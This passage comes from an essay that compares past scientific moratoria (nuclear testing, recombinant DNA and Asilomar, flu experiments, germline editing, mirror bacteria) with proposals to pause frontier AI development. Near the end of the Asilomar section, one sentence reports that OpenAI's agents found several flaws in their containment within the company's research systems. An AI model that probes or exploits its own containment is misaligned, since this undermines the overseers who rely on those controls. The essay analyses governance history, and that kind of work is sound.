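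Few of the signatories were involved in testing bombs, so they were asking governments to give something up without giving up anything themselves. President Eisenhower complained that scientists seemed to be straying outside their field. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that fallout was a minor danger and that the United States needed the tests. The public had to choose between eminent experts who disagreed, as it now does with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun on AI.

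In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. They had signed no treaty, so each could resume at any time. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

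The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on verification. Each could detect an open-air explosion from far away, but neither could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without inspecting the site. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union would not accept as many visits as they wanted.

The petition came before both the 1958 halt and the treaty, but other events probably did more to bring them about. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and turned many people against testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers a strong reason to reach some agreement.

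### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus suspected of causing cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A worried colleague telephoned Berg, who dismissed the objection at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

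His decision didn't stop anyone else. By 1974 other scientists were requesting materials for just the kind of experiment he had given up, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Berg and ten colleagues then published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

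- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories also wanted an international meeting early the next year, and they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

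Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the moratorium was "universally observed". That can only be true of open research. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the international meeting.

The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. It had 155 participants, including 21 journalists, and voted on its conclusions by a show of hands, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead with suitable containment. A draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment,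 ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory to airlocks, showers and filtered air. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The general pause had therefore lasted seven months. In 1976 the NIH turned the conclusions into guidelines for the research it funded. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the guidelines did not bind private companies. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further. It used its public health powers to halt all recombinant DNA work for three months while a panel that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders studied the risks.

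Cambridge kept its scientists. Dozens of neighbouring communities later passed rules of their own, and the Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry by making investors more confident that a frightened public would not suddenly shut a laboratory down. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the case at least shows that a short halt and strict rules need not drive an industry away.

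Compliance worsened as the work became more valuable. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977. A researcher racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept studying the results after learning of the breach, although they eventually destroyed the material. The university investigated only after rumours spread. The biotechnology company Genentech legally avoided the guidelines, which were aimed at natural genes, by building an artificial insulin gene.

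The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. *Scientific slop*, which discusses AI's effects on genetics research, attributes the loss of most of the restrictions within a decade to competitive pressure. There was commercial pressure, but Yi also mentions new evidence. Biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so a bacterium was less likely to make something harmful from them by accident.

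### Flu viruses

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

These researchers were halting their own work, so they could begin the pause without persuading anyone else, and nobody could force them to continue it. They extended it to about a year and ended it themselves in January 2013, saying that they had explained the benefits of the research and that governments had had time to review their rules. Researchers in countries that had not finished that review, including the United States, were to keep waiting.

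In October 2014 the American government suspended new funding for experiments that might make the viruses behind flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals or help them spread. Hundreds of scientists had signed a statement in July calling for limits on such work. That summer, government laboratories had also mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The accidents and the call for limits came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, as with OpenAI's pause in July 2026 and the staff letter that followed it.

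The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a new system for reviewing proposals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted about half of them. Laboratories that didn't need US government money could ignore it.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations would inherit the change. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published articles against using it to make babies. *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) described the article in *Science* as a call for a moratorium, although that article only "strongly discouraged" such use. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published appeal, then a larger conference. Berg himself helped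 to organise the talks.

The December 2015 conference concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 superintelligence statement sets two very similar conditions, and neither the conference nor the statement specified who would decide when society had agreed.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A few colleagues had known of his plans, but the public learned of them only after the births. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The scientists' appeals had persuaded nearly everyone in the field, but one determined researcher could still do the work in secret.

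In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on the clinical use of human germline editing. They wanted governments to commit voluntarily to allowing none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments have not agreed on a global moratorium, although many countries ban the practice under their own laws. Scientific academies meanwhile convened an international commission. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) called the commission premature and argued that a single body should not set the agenda for countries with very different approaches to regulation.

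### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

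Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal by signing. But they thought success was at least a decade away for anyone, and no company depended on the work. It is too early to call this halt a success, because nobody can make a mirror cell yet.

Like the superintelligence statement, the warning about mirror bacteria is an appeal not to create something that doesn't exist yet. It was easier to accept because hardly anyone wanted to build mirror bacteria, unlike superintelligence.

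### Which halts held

| Halt | Callers' own work? | Public money | Who had to agree | How visible a breach was | Commercial stakes | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Mostly no | Yes | Three governments | High in the open air, low underground | Low, but high military stakes | Almost three years, then a treaty on some tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Mostly | Researchers in many countries | Low | Low at first | Seven months, then containment rules |
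| Flu experiments, 2012 | Yes | Mostly | A few dozen researchers | Low until publication | Low | One year |
| US flu funding, 2014 | Partly | Yes | One government | High for grant-makers | Low | Three years |
| Genome editing, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Anyone with the skills and a clinic | Low until a birth | Moderate | Until the births of 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Partly | Mostly | A few research groups | Low | Very low | No known attempt |
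| Frontier AI training, 2023 | Mostly no | No | A few companies | Low without inspectors | Very high | Never began |

The recombinant DNA and flu researchers could start their pauses quickly because they were asking for restraint from themselves and their close colleagues. Pauling's appeal depended on governments, and the AI pause letter depended on companies whose leaders had not signed it. But the DNA and flu researchers could also end their voluntary pauses themselves, and both were over within about a year.

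A public agency that funds research can enforce a halt without a new law by withholding grants, as the NIH could. A company that pays for its own training runs doesn't depend on those grants, so the government would need legislation or some other legal power to stop it.

AI looks easier to halt than most of these cases in only one respect, the small number of actors. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas any well-equipped biology laboratory could have tried the experiments that Berg's group wanted to defer. Inspectors would still have to find out what the companies' chips were doing, much as American negotiators in 1963 had to know whether a tremor came from an earthquake or a nuclear test.

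The clearest difference between the earlier moratoria and an AI pause is the commercial stakes. The recombinant DNA pause took place just before the field became a business. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. In the earlier cases, scientists never persuaded a large, profitable industry to stop its main line of work, which is what an AI pause would require.

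### Asilomar as a model for AI

Campaigners often cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it to argue that researchers might voluntarily accept bans on some research. After the pause letter, Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* presented the 1975 meeting as a guide for AI. The Future of Life Institute had held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. The pause letter quotes one of them.

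In both cases, people who understood a new technology warned about it before it had caused a disaster, and they wanted time to work out safety rules. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a case study by Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys. She found that the risks in both debates were relatively new and complex to reason about.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting was called to decide whether to end a research pause, and it lifted most of the pause. Only a narrow set of experiments remained off limits, and the participants expected to revise the rules as they learned more. The 2025 proposal would ban research that makes AI more capable even without extra computing power, along with research into new ways of making chips that inspectors couldn't track. Asilomar is evidence that scientists will accept a narrow, temporary ban on their own work, but it is little evidence about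 whether they would accept a broad one with no end date.

The biologists could also replace the pause with safeguards, working behind airlocks and using weakened bacteria while they learned more. The signatories of the 2023 letter hoped that AI researchers would develop equivalent protocols during the pause itself. Anthropic has since modelled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on those for biological laboratories. The comparison has limits, because a weakened bacterium can't look for flaws in its containment, whereas OpenAI's agents found several in the company's research systems.

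Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the order of events also differed. Berg's pause gave scientists time to hold a conference and write rules. The AI principles came six years before the pause letter, so the letter was partly an admission that the principles had not done enough.

Critics of the Asilomar approach mainly object that it lets the people who develop a technology decide which of its dangers count. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Yi reports that the planners considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. The activist group Science for the People sent the participants an open letter arguing that such decisions needed public participation. Cobb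 reports that Sydney Brenner, another organiser, said most people "just read and threw away" the document.

Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. He was probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in less than four days. But the narrow agenda left out what some participants considered the greatest danger. One working group proposed a treaty against genetically altered microbes for military use, but the organisers left the proposal out of the statement put to the vote. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, covered such weapons, but the Soviet programme secretly violated it, which shows that the group had good reason to worry.

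*CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the popular account of the Asilomar conference "Asilomar-in-memory" and describes it as a mythic construct. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a later article in the same magazine, argues that self-policing by technical experts is never enough. The voluntary pauses on recombinant DNA and flu research suggest that it can be enough for a few months, though government rules followed in both cases.

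An AI meeting on the Asilomar model could make a similar mistake. If researchers and company leaders limited the agenda to escaped models and cyberattacks, they might agree sooner but leave out the concentration of power, which AI experts ranked among their main concerns in the 2025 Delphi study. The superintelligence statement departs from the Asilomar model by making public support a condition for going ahead.

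### The calls that people forget

These cases are a poor guide to how often such calls succeed, because people mostly remember the ones that had some effect. Suppose scientists made 100 calls for a halt and 10 succeeded. If historians wrote about all 10 successes but only 10 of the failures, their readers would think that half of all calls succeed, rather than one in ten.

Some earlier appeals failed. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his results anyway. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, and ten years later there was still no treaty. In 2022 more than 380 academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but governments did not adopt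 one.

Six halts are also too few to show which condition matters most. The recombinant DNA and flu researchers were restricting their own work, relied largely on public money and had little profit to lose, so any of these could explain why their pauses held. The cases don't show that the halts were necessary, either. No epidemic is known to have come from recombinant DNA research, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the danger was small from the start.
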